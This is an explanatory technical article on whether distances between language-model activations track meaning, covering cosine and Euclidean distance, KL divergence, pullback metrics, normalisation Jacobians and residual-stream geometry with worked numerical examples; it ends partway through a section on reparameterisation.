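# Do distances between language-model activations reflect distances in meaning?

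## What would it mean for activation distances to track meaning?

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its predictions from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, often judge how similar two concepts are to a model by how close their vectors are. If the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are almost identical, researchers would naturally conclude that the model treats the two words almost alike. But the usual measures of closeness, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, depend only on the two vectors, not on the rest of the network, which determines what effect those vectors have. Whether close vectors have close meanings therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends a good deal on how "meaning" and "track" are defined.

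### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's vector in a learned table. In GPT-2-small, an old model that researchers still study because it takes little compute to run, each vector has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

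An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A message of nine tokens has nine activations at every layer, so measuring the distance between two whole messages requires choosing how to combine them, and there is no agreed way to do this. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) tried eight methods on prompts of different lengths. It used four distances, two of them between the averages of all token activations, and computed each with and without first rescaling the activations to length one.

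Most current models also normalise the residual stream at the entrance to each attention and feed-forward part. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The vector's direction survives the division and its length drops out. After the last layer comes one more normalisation, followed by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2-small). The dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With $h_L$ for the residual stream after the last layer and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix,

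$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big).$$

The result $p$ is the next-token distribution, a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot produces its reply by repeatedly drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text, and running the model again to get a new distribution.

### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

The Euclidean distance between activations $x$ and $y$ is the length of the straight line between them, $\|x-y\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

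$$\cos\theta = \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. (Cosine distance is one minus this number.)

An activation's nearest neighbour can depend on whether we use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Take three activations with only two numbers each: $a=(3,4)$, $b=(6,8)$ and $c=(4,3)$. The Euclidean distance from $a$ is 5 to $b$ and about 1.41 to $c$, so $c$ is closer. But $b$ is closer by cosine similarity, because it points in the same direction as $a$ and so has a cosine of 1 with it, while $c$ has a cosine of 0.96.

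Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance disagree about which pairs are closer only because vectors differ in length. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) gives the identity that links the two measures, $\cos\theta = 1-\tfrac12\|\hat x-\hat y\|^2$, where $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the two vectors rescaled to length one. Among vectors of equal length, both measures therefore rank all pairs from closest to farthest in the same order.

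The distance therefore depends on the reading point, the exact place in the network from which a researcher takes the activation. $a$ and $b$ are 5 apart before normalisation but become the same vector after it, so a layer computes the same thing from both. This is a good reason to use cosine. The explanatory post *LLM Basics* gives another, which is that logits are dot products and calculating them doesn't involve Euclidean distance. Length still matters, though, because the residual stream keeps its length between normalisations, and the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. You's work also lists cases in which length carries information, such as how informative a word is or how confident a prediction is.

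In real models, the choice of distance measure can change the result. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tracks, layer by layer, which alternative end states compete with the one that a token's own residual stream will reach. Almost no new competitors enter over much of the depth when measured by Euclidean distance, but the set of competitors keeps changing in several of the models when measured by cosine, most of all in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

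### Three things that go by the name of semantic distance

Concept distance is a property of the subject matter, and we can define it without reference to any model. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values together with a distance between them. For the years of a century, the distance is the number of years between two values. For dates, it is the shorter way around the calendar, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart. Weekdays form a circle in the same way. For a hierarchy, it is the distance along the branches of the tree.

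Behavioural distance is how much the model's output differs between two inputs, or between two activations. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the two next-token distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average, over tokens drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of the token's probability under $p$ divided by its probability under $q$. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so many studies average the two directions. For example, if $p$ gives two tokens equal probability and $q$ gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 from $p$ to $q$ and 0.37 from $q$ to $p$.

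Rated similarity is how alike people judge two words or texts to be, usually on a numerical scale. Cosine is well regarded partly because of such ratings. You reports that researchers preferred cosine for GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors that predates the transformer, because it correlated better with human judgements.

These quantities can diverge when a single word changes. Suppose one bank customer writes "There is a charge in my account that I do not recognise" and another writes "on my account". Most readers would rate the messages as nearly identical in meaning, yet a model's reply may change. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, replaced single tokens in 200 bank-customer messages and measured how far the next-token distribution moved. In both models they tested, swaps involving function words ("in" to "on" is one of their examples) moved it more than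 other kinds of edit did.

That result covers all function words, and some of those swaps do change the meaning, such as "my" to "your", which changes whose account it is. A cleaner case is an edit that replaced "you" with the French "Vous" in one message. A translator would call the words equivalent, but the model replied entirely in French, and none of the other 49 edits to that message had a larger effect. The bank had instructed the model to answer in the customer's language, so this was not a malfunction. The word carried information about the reply that a similarity rating would leave out. A tiny activation distance for this pair would match the similarity ratings but not the change in behaviour, while a large distance would match the change in behaviour but not the ratings.

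### How closely a distance can track

The strictest standard requires distances between activations to be proportional to distances in meaning at every scale. If one pair of concepts is twice as far apart in meaning as another pair, its activations must also be twice as far apart. Mathematicians call a map with this property a scaled isometry.

A much weaker requirement is that the distances are in the right order, so that concepts further apart in meaning always have activations that are further apart, but the ratios can be anything. An even weaker one is that only the nearest neighbours are right. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives an example with vectors for 171 emotion words. The closest vector to "afraid" is "scared", with a cosine of 0.987, followed by "frightened" at 0.983, while "terrified" is further off at 0.933. In cosine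 distance, "terrified" is about five times as far from "afraid" as "scared" is (0.067 against 0.013). The neighbours are sensible, but that doesn't show that "terrified" is five times as far in meaning.

Correct small distances require proportionality, but only between concepts that are close together. They can hold while the larger distances are in the wrong order. For example, a model might store seven successive decades as points evenly spaced around three-quarters of a circle of radius 1. Each decade is the same distance, 0.77, from the next, as it should be. But the straight line from the first decade to the last has length 1.41, and the line from the first to the fourth has length 1.85, so the last decade is closer to the first than the fourth is. Distances measured along the curve would be in the right order. Modell and colleagues build their theory on a local condition of this sort,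 and they describe the meaning of distance in a model's representation space as an open question in interpretability.

To test tracking, researchers usually compute the correlation between concept distances and activation distances over many pairs of items. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each distance with its rank, so it tests only order. It is 1 when the two rankings match exactly. Pearson's linear correlation uses the distances themselves and is 1 when the points of a scatter plot fall on a rising straight line. Suppose four pairs have concept distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and activation distances of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The rank correlation is 1 and the linear correlation is about 0.82.

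A linear correlation of 1 does not mean that activation distance is proportional to concept distance, because the line need not pass through zero. If concept distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to activation distances of 11, 12, 13 and 14, both coefficients equal 1, but activation distance grows by only about 27% while concept distance quadruples. Both coefficients also pool all pairs, so when most pairs are far apart, a high value is weak evidence about nearest neighbours or small distances.

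The scale of the target also affects the linear correlation. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small step, so Cavanagh and colleagues take its square root before computing that correlation. Taking the square root doesn't change the rank correlation.

### Where research relies on these distances

The emotion vectors in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) are typical of work that groups concepts by closeness. To make each vector, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with a given emotion, averaged the residual-stream activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then used cosine similarity to check whether a new prompt evoked an emotion not mentioned in it.

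Others use cosine to compare linear probes. A probe is a direction in activation space that a simple classifier has learned, for instance to separate true statements from false ones. Two probes that point the same way should classify activations similarly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested this by training a probe on one dataset and scoring it on another. On a group of general language benchmarks, the plain cosine between the two datasets' own probes accounted for 6% of the variation in those scores, while a cosine that gives more weight to the directions in which the data vary accounted for 94%. In the other conditions, plain cosine accounted for between 42% and 72%.

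Steering also depends on distance, though less obviously. A researcher steers a model by adding a multiple of some vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h+\alpha v$, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues express the steering strength as a fraction of the average Euclidean length of the activations at that layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses cosine similarity to check how well a steering vector fits the individual examples used to build it. In *FishBack* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues object that the common methods treat steps of the same length as if they changed the model's predictions equally in every direction.

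The last use has been tested most directly. Many studies score a layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output, assuming that a layer that barely changes the vector's direction matters little. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time and measured how accuracy changed. Layer 16 of the model OLMo looks unimportant by the cosine score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Across all the middle layers and tasks, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, since removing a more important layer should reduce accuracy more, but these correlations are weak. Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that for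 any score, however small, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has that score and whose accuracy drops to zero when that layer is removed.

Their explanation is a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a slight change. Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) report evidence consistent with this in *Output-Aware Block Influence*. They used a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers to carry each layer's input and output forward to the end of the network, then measured the angle between them there. After they removed the eight layers that scored lowest on this measure from Gemma-3-12B, its accuracy over a set of standard tasks was 50.6%, compared with 31.3% when they chose the layers by ordinary cosine and 60.0% for the intact model. However, ranking layers only by the size of the change after carrying it forward gave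 worse results than ordinary cosine in all three models they tested.

Activation distances raise the same doubt in a more general form. Later layers respond strongly to steps in some directions and hardly at all to steps in others, so two steps of equal length can have very different effects. A single correction to the distance formula would fix this if the layers were linear, but they are nonlinear, so how much they stretch or shrink a step also depends on the activation where it starts. Two activations that are close in Euclidean distance may therefore give very different token distributions, and two distant ones may give nearly the same distribution, as Mabrok (2026) notes in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. One can calculate how much this matters in a given model with the pullback metric, which measures a small step by its length after the later layers have transformed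 it.

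## How does a nonlinear layer stretch some directions and compress others?

The pullback metric gives each activation a matrix that describes how the layer stretches small steps from that activation. Deriving it takes only calculus and matrix multiplication, and we can work out much of it by hand for a transformer's normalisation and residual connections.

### From a small step to a metric

Let $f$ be any part of a network, whether one layer or everything from one layer to the last, and let $x$ be the activation that goes into it. The Jacobian $J$ of $f$ at $x$ is a matrix with one row for every output number and one column for every input number. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. After a small step $\delta$ from $x$, the output is

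$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta,$$

so a step $\delta$ before the layer becomes a step $J\delta$ after it. For a linear function this is exact. For a nonlinear one it gets better as the step gets smaller. The squared length of the new step is

$$\|J\delta\|^2=(J\delta)^\top(J\delta)=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta=\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top J.$$

The matrix $G$ is called the pullback metric because it carries the output's measure of length back to the input. If $G$ is the identity matrix, the formula is the ordinary Euclidean one. Hauberg's textbook *Differential geometry for generative modeling* (2025) notes that rotating all the outputs changes $J$ but not $G$, because rotations don't change lengths. The construction came into machine learning through generative models, and *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) was one of the early papers to use it.

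If a matrix $H$ defines the lengths of small steps in the output, the pullback metric is $J^\top H J$. Cavanagh and colleagues use this general form for language models. The simpler Euclidean case, where $H$ is the identity, is enough to show how stretching works.

The Jacobian from a whole message to the logits has more than a billion entries in a language model with a modern vocabulary. Cavanagh and colleagues never build it, because automatic differentiation can compute $J\delta$ for a chosen step $\delta$ in a single pass through the model.

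Once we have $G$, the usual formulas of geometry carry over. The angle between two small steps from the same activation, as it will be after the layer, is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\delta_1^\top G\,\delta_2}{\sqrt{\delta_1^\top G\,\delta_1}\,\sqrt{\delta_2^\top G\,\delta_2}}.$$

To find the length of a path, we cut it into small steps, measure each one with the $G$ that holds at that place, and add them up. For a path $c(t)$ with velocity $\dot c(t)$ this gives

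$$\text{length}=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot c(t)^\top\, G_{c(t)}\,\dot c(t)}\;dt,$$

which equals the ordinary length of the path's image in the output. A geodesic is a shortest path between two points, and its length is the geodesic distance between them. There can be several geodesics: every meridian from the North Pole to the South Pole is equally short. Searching for a shortest path in thousands of dimensions is a lot of work, so Cavanagh and colleagues measure the length of the straight line from one prompt to the other instead. This can't be less than the geodesic distance, but it can be more.

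How unevenly can a layer stretch? Any matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values of $J$, and their squares are the eigenvalues of $G$. They turn a small circle of steps around $x$ into an ellipse. If $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest of them,

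$$\sigma_{\min}\|\delta\|\;\le\;\|J\delta\|\;\le\;\sigma_{\max}\|\delta\|.$$

The ratio $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is the condition number. With $\kappa=3$, a step in one direction can change the output three times as much as an equally long step in another. The condition number also limits how much the layer can distort angles. Two perpendicular steps can end up with a cosine of at most $(\kappa^2-1)/(\kappa^2+1)$. For $\kappa=3$ this is 0.8, so a 90-degree angle can shrink to about 37 degrees. The layer acts near $x$ as a scaled isometry, keeping all distances in proportion, only when all the singular values are equal.

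### A two-dimensional example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs,

$$f(u,v)=\left(2u,\ \tfrac12v^2\right),\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&v\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&v^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer doubles every step in the $u$ direction. It multiplies a small step in the $v$ direction by $|v|$, so the step shrinks when $|v| < 1$ and grows when $|v| > 1$.

Consider the step from $v=0$ to $v=1$ and the step from $v=1$ to $v=2$, with $u$ fixed. Both have length 1 before the layer. Their lengths after it are

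$$\int_0^1 v\,dv=0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_1^2 v\,dv=1.5,$$

which we can check directly, as $v^2/2$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 2. The Euclidean distance between the inputs misses a threefold difference.

These steps are too long for the metric at a single point to be accurate. Using only the $G$ at the start of each step gives lengths of 0 and 1. Averaging the lengths from the two ends gives 0.5 and 1.5, which are exact here because the stretch grows at a constant rate. Cavanagh and colleagues compare the same options for pairs of prompts: the metric at one prompt, the average over both prompts, and an integral along the line between them.

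The layer also changes angles. The steps $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ start 45 degrees apart. The layer maps them to $(2,0)$ and $(2,v)$, so the tangent of the angle between them becomes $v/2$.

| $v$ | Stretch along $u$ | Stretch along $v$ | Condition number | Angle between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.9° |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 26.6° |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 45° |
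| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 63.4° |

At $v=0.1$, the layer nearly flattens the part that distinguishes the two steps, so they are almost parallel afterward. At $v=2$, it stretches both directions equally, so the angle between the steps doesn't change.

When length is measured in the layer's output, the shortest path between two inputs is usually not a straight line in the input space. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ maps to an arc of a parabola with length 2.96. The straight line in the output, from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$, has length 2.83, and the input path that produces it is $v=2\sqrt u$. Along this path, $v$ rises quickly at first, where steps in the $v$ direction add little length in the output.

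Geodesic distance can also be large between two inputs that have the same output. The points $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ both map to $(0,0.5)$, but every path between them crosses $v=0$, so its image must go down to the horizontal axis and back up. The shortest such path has length 1. The pullback distance between two activations therefore measures how much the output changes along the shortest path between them, which can be far more than the difference between the two outputs.

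### Uneven, varying and curved

People often call activation space "curved" when $G$ is not the identity. The term covers three different situations, each with its own remedy.

In the simplest case, $G$ weights some directions more than others, but by the same factors everywhere. A linear layer $f(x)=Wx$ has $J=W$ at every point, so $G=W^\top W$. The space is flat, and straight lines are still shortest paths. Euclidean distance between the original activations is the wrong measure, but multiplying every activation by $W$ before measuring corrects all distances at once.

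*Curved Inference* (2025) uses a metric of this kind, $G=U^\top U$, where $U$ is the unembedding matrix. It measures a step in the residual stream by how far the logits would move if the unembedding acted on the stream directly. This leaves out the final normalisation, which would make $G$ depend on the activation. The curvature in the title is that of the path an activation takes from layer to layer, and a path can bend even in a flat space.

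In the two-dimensional example, $G$ varies from point to point, so no single matrix can correct it. But the space is still flat, because for $v>0$ the metric is exactly Euclidean in the coordinates $a=2u$ and $b=v^2/2$.

This works for any smooth map between two spaces with the same number of dimensions, provided that $J$ has full rank and we measure the output by Euclidean distance. The metric is then Euclidean when we use the outputs as coordinates. The map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at a later one, at a single token position and with the rest of the text fixed, is such a map wherever $J$ has no zero singular values. Its metric may be extremely uneven across directions and vary a great deal between activations, but it has no curvature.

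If a space is truly curved, no coordinates make all its distances Euclidean, even within a small region. In polar coordinates, where $r$ is the distance from a centre, flat paper has the metric $\mathrm{diag}(1,r^2)$. A sphere of radius 1, with $r$ measured along the surface from the pole, has the metric $\mathrm{diag}(1,\sin^2 r)$. Both matrices vary from point to point, but only the sphere is curved. A circle with $r=1$ has a circumference of 6.28 on the paper and 5.29 on the sphere, and no change of coordinates will alter that. Gauss proved the general result in 1827, and Hauberg explains that it is why every flat map of the Earth distorts distances.

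Arvanitidis and colleagues conclude that a latent space is curved because $G$ changes across it. But $G$ can also change across a flat space, as the two-dimensional example shows. Their generators have many more outputs than latent dimensions, though, so they can produce surfaces with true curvature.

A surface can look bent without having intrinsic curvature. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder doesn't stretch it, so distances along the sheet stay the same. One-dimensional curves never have intrinsic curvature, because we can always straighten them without stretching them. The three-quarter circle of decades is a one-dimensional curve, so distances along it work as they do on a straight line.

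A trained network can stretch some regions of its input space more than others in a way that helps with its task. Hauberg computed the pullback metric of a small network that sorts irises into three species from a two-dimensional projection of their measurements. The metric behaves quite differently near the boundaries between species than elsewhere, which suggests that the network stretches the space there and so separates the species. Two flowers on opposite sides of a boundary may be far apart in the output even if their inputs are close.

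### Steps of length zero

If $J$ has a singular value of zero, a small step in the corresponding direction doesn't change the output to first order, so the pullback metric $G$ gives that step a length of zero. $G$ is then degenerate and not strictly a metric, because a metric must give every nonzero step a positive length. Most authors still call it the "pullback metric".

A network often compresses some directions to length zero because it has more inputs than outputs. A classifier with three classes produces three probabilities that sum to one, so its output can move in only two independent directions, however many inputs it has. A narrow point inside the network has the same effect. Cavanagh and colleagues treat all the token vectors of a message as one long input, which can affect the next token only through a single hidden state. In GPT-2-small, a message of nine tokens has 6,912 input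 numbers and the hidden state has 768, so at least 6,144 independent directions have length zero.

A layer can also lose rank only at certain points. In the two-dimensional example, the stretch along $v$ is zero only at $v=0$. A step of 0.1 along $v$ from that point has zero length under $G$ but moves the output by 0.005. A long step can therefore change the output even when its length, measured at the starting point, is zero.

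Keeping the output the same over a longer distance requires recomputing the zero directions along the way. In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) built an algorithm that does this. It computes $G$ at the current input, picks a random eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, takes a short step along it and repeats. A companion algorithm follows eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues to reach inputs that the model treats differently. They demonstrated both on a transformer that classifies handwritten digits and on two versions of the language model BERT. Long steps drift away from the zero-length path, but short steps take many iterations to cover much distance. Finding the eigenvectors is the slowest part, and the time it takes grows as the cube of the number of inputs.

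Benfenati and colleagues also prove that if a path of length zero connects two inputs, their outputs are identical. The converse is false because the inputs that share an output may form separate pieces, and any path between two pieces changes the output along the way. In the two-dimensional example, the points $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ lie in separate pieces.

For a single activation in GPT-2-small, the normalisation makes $G$ degenerate. The number of dimensions doesn't explain this, because the activation has far fewer dimensions than there are logits.

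### Normalisation and the case for cosine

RMSNorm without its learned constants rescales an activation $h$ with $d$ entries to length $\sqrt d$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h)=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Write $\hat h=h/\|h\|$ for the direction of $h$. A small step $\delta$ changes the length of $h$ by only the part of $\delta$ that lies along $\hat h$, so $\|h+\delta\|\approx\|h\|+\hat h^\top\delta$. Dividing by this new length and keeping only the terms that are linear in $\delta$, we get

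$$\frac{h+\delta}{\|h+\delta\|}\approx\hat h+\frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(\delta-\hat h\,\hat h^\top\delta\right).$$

The Jacobian, which Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, gives in the same form, is therefore

$$J=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\left(I-\hat h\hat h^\top\right).$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a step that points along $h$ and leaves the rest alone. Applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so the pullback metric is

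$$G=\frac{d}{\|h\|^2}\left(I-\hat h\hat h^\top\right).$$

The Jacobian of normalisation has one singular value of zero, and the other $d-1$ are all $\sqrt d/\|h\|$. A small step that only lengthens or shortens the activation therefore has length zero after normalisation, while all small steps at right angles to the activation are scaled equally. For example, at $h=(3,4)$ a small step along $(3,4)$ disappears, and a small step at right angles to it is multiplied by 0.28. At $(6,8)$, which is twice as long, the factor is 0.14. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes this as a brake on earlier layers, because if a layer lengthens the activation, the next normalisation shrinks any disturbance by the same factor.

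Under this metric, adding up small steps gives a distance between two activations of $\sqrt d$ times the angle between them. The best argument for cosine similarity on activations is that it compares them by angle, which matches what the next part of the network receives.

Cosine distance and angle rank pairs in the same order, but they aren't proportional. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives the approximation $1-\cos\theta\approx\theta^2/2$ for small angles, so doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the cosine distance. This is why "terrified" is five times as far from "afraid" as "scared" is by cosine distance, but only 2.3 times as far by angle (21 degrees against 9).

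*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives a different argument for angles: activations in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer, and Euclidean distance mixes up which concept is present with how strongly it is present. The growth with depth is a good reason not to compare Euclidean distances across layers. It doesn't settle whether angles are better within one layer, because lengthening every activation by the same factor would leave the nearest neighbours unchanged.

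The argument from normalisation applies only to angles measured from the origin, but many researchers subtract an average activation before computing cosines. For example, the vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ are 11 degrees apart, but after we subtract their average, $(10,0)$, they point in opposite directions. The centred cosine may be useful for other reasons, but it isn't the cosine of the angle that normalisation preserves.

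Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this removes the activation's component along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, after which LayerNorm rescales what is left. Two directions now have length zero, $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and the direction of the activation itself. The matching similarity is the cosine between the mean-subtracted vectors, which equals the Pearson correlation between their entries.

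In practice, LayerNorm also does not quite erase length, because implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance $s$ of the entries to avoid dividing by zero. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) includes this constant in the Jacobian of LayerNorm. A step along the mean-subtracted activation is then multiplied by $\varepsilon/(s+\varepsilon)$ relative to a step at right angles to it. With $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, this makes it about a hundred thousand times smaller.

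The learned constants, together called the gain $\gamma$, matter much more. As *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes it out, they put a diagonal matrix in front of the Jacobian:

$$J=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I-\hat h\hat h^\top\right).$$

With a gain, normalisation still removes changes of length, but changes of equal angle no longer have equal effects. For example, if $r=(1,0,0)$, $s=(1,0.2,0)$ and $t=(1,0,0.3)$, then $s$ is closer to $r$ by cosine (0.98 against 0.96 for $t$). A gain of $(1,2,1)$ makes $s$ proportional to $(1,0.4,0)$ and lowers its cosine with $r$ to 0.93, so $t$ is now closer. Each attention and feed-forward part has its own normalisation and gain, so the same activation can have different nearest neighbours in different parts. A researcher studying what a particular part receives should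 use the activation after that part's gain.

Bouhsine's defence of cosine depends on how the model was trained. If training keeps the vectors at length one, as in many systems built for comparing sentences or images, the model learns to work with angles. Normalising vectors only after training doesn't ensure this, because the model may have stretched some coordinates during training. Language models fall between these cases because their training includes normalisation, but a gain and a weight matrix follow it, and nothing holds the residual stream itself to a fixed length.

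The residual connection goes around the normalisation, so a difference in length between two activations can become a difference in direction one layer later. Suppose that the activations are $(3,0)$ and $(6,0)$. Their cosine is 1, so the next part computes the same update from both, say $(0,4)$. Adding this update to the original activations gives $(3,4)$ and $(6,4)$, whose cosine is 0.94, so later layers can process them differently. Apart from $\varepsilon$ and the gain, angle is therefore the exact geometry only for what a single part computes from its input, and for an activation read just before the final normalisation, which has no residual connection around it.

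### Residual blocks and depth

Write $g$ for what an attention or feed-forward part computes from the normalised activation. The block as a whole maps $h$ to $h+g(\mathrm{norm}(h))$, and its Jacobian is

$$J=I+B,\qquad B=J_g\,J_{\mathrm{norm}},$$

where $I$ comes from the residual connection and $B$ is the block's own contribution. For a feed-forward part with weight matrices $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$, the first factor is $J_g=W_{\text{down}}\,D\,W_{\text{up}}$. The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit, and it is here that the nonlinearity comes in. With ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, every slope is 0 or 1. $J_g$ stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. Smoother functions make it change gradually.

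Feed-forward layers usually have about four hidden units for every number in the residual stream. This width keeps ReLU from flattening many directions, even though it switches off about half the units in an untrained network. Everett shows that at the start of training, two hidden units per number are enough for the units that remain on to cover every direction.

If $B$ is small, the block changes distances little. When the largest singular value of $B$ is $b<1$, every singular value of $I+B$ lies between $1-b$ and $1+b$, so the condition number of $I+B$ is at most $(1+b)/(1-b)$. With $b=0.1$ that bound is about 1.22, so the block stretches one direction at most about 22% more than another. A large $B$ can also preserve relative distances. If $B=I$, for example, the block doubles the length of every step, so the ratios between distances stay the same.

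The normalisation helps keep $B$ small, since $J_{\mathrm{norm}}$ contains the factor $\sqrt d/\|h\|$ and shrinks as the residual stream gets longer. In Everett's untrained networks, which had only feed-forward blocks, the stream's length grew with the square root of depth, so $B$ shrank. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, which makes the Jacobian $J_{\mathrm{norm}}(I+J_g)$ and prevents this growth. After 384 blocks, the sum of the blocks' own Jacobians was 14 times the size of the identity in that older design and 2.4 times in the modern one.

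Everett found that the older design loses effective rank essentially because of repeated rescaling, which keeps each block's contribution large relative to the residual connection. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the Jacobian's weight, computed here from the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. Every normalisation also deletes a direction, but the deleted directions accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

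Over several blocks the Jacobians multiply:

$$J_{\text{total}}=(I+B_L)\cdots(I+B_2)(I+B_1).$$

Even mild distortion can build up across blocks. With $b=0.1$ and 32 blocks, the largest possible stretch is $1.1^{32}\approx21$ and the smallest is $0.9^{32}\approx0.034$, so one direction could be stretched about 600 times as much as another. Reaching that limit would require every block to stretch the same direction and shrink the same other one. Two layers that both stretch by $\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ combine to $\mathrm{diag}(4,\tfrac14)$, but if the second stretches by $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$ instead, they cancel and leave no distortion. Multiplying the layers' condition numbers therefore gives only an upper limit on the total distortion, and the actual distortion has to be calculated from the product of their matrices.

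Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this build-up as a growth rate, borrowed from the study of chaotic systems. If the Jacobian over $T$ layers has a singular value $s$, the rate is

$$\chi=\frac1T\log s.$$

Steps in a direction grow with depth if its rate is positive and shrink if it is negative. A singular value of 21 over 32 layers corresponds to growth of 10% per layer. A modest difference in rate between two directions compounds into a large difference in effect by the end of a deep network.

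Individual blocks in trained models stretch some directions far more than others. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports typical condition numbers between about a hundred and a million for single layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

$J$ changes from one activation to the next, but the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic for reading activations as words, averages it over many texts to get a single matrix. Ostrow and colleagues warn that this average need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians, and they show in four open models that its singular values can be very different from theirs. In the two-dimensional example, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ at $v=1$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2,-1)$ at $v=-1$. From their average, $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, we would wrongly conclude that steps along $v$ have no effect at either point. Averaging $G$ avoids this error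 because $G$ is $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ at both points, but it still hides any differences in stretching between activations.

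## Does the residual stream have one correct measure of distance?

No single measure of distance is correct for the residual stream, but the choice is narrower than some researchers have argued. The pullback metric measures a change in the activations by its effect on the output, so we first have to choose how to measure changes in the output. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity avoid that choice but have a more basic problem. Different weights can compute exactly the same function while placing the activations at different distances from each other, so the function alone doesn't determine those distances.

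Researchers call such a change of weights a reparameterisation, and the freedom to make it a gauge freedom, a term from physics.

### Same outputs, different distances

Suppose that two activations are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ just after the final normalisation and its gain. They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Now multiply the gain by $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$. The activations become $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and their cosine is

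$$\frac{100-1}{100+1}=\frac{99}{101}\approx0.98.$$

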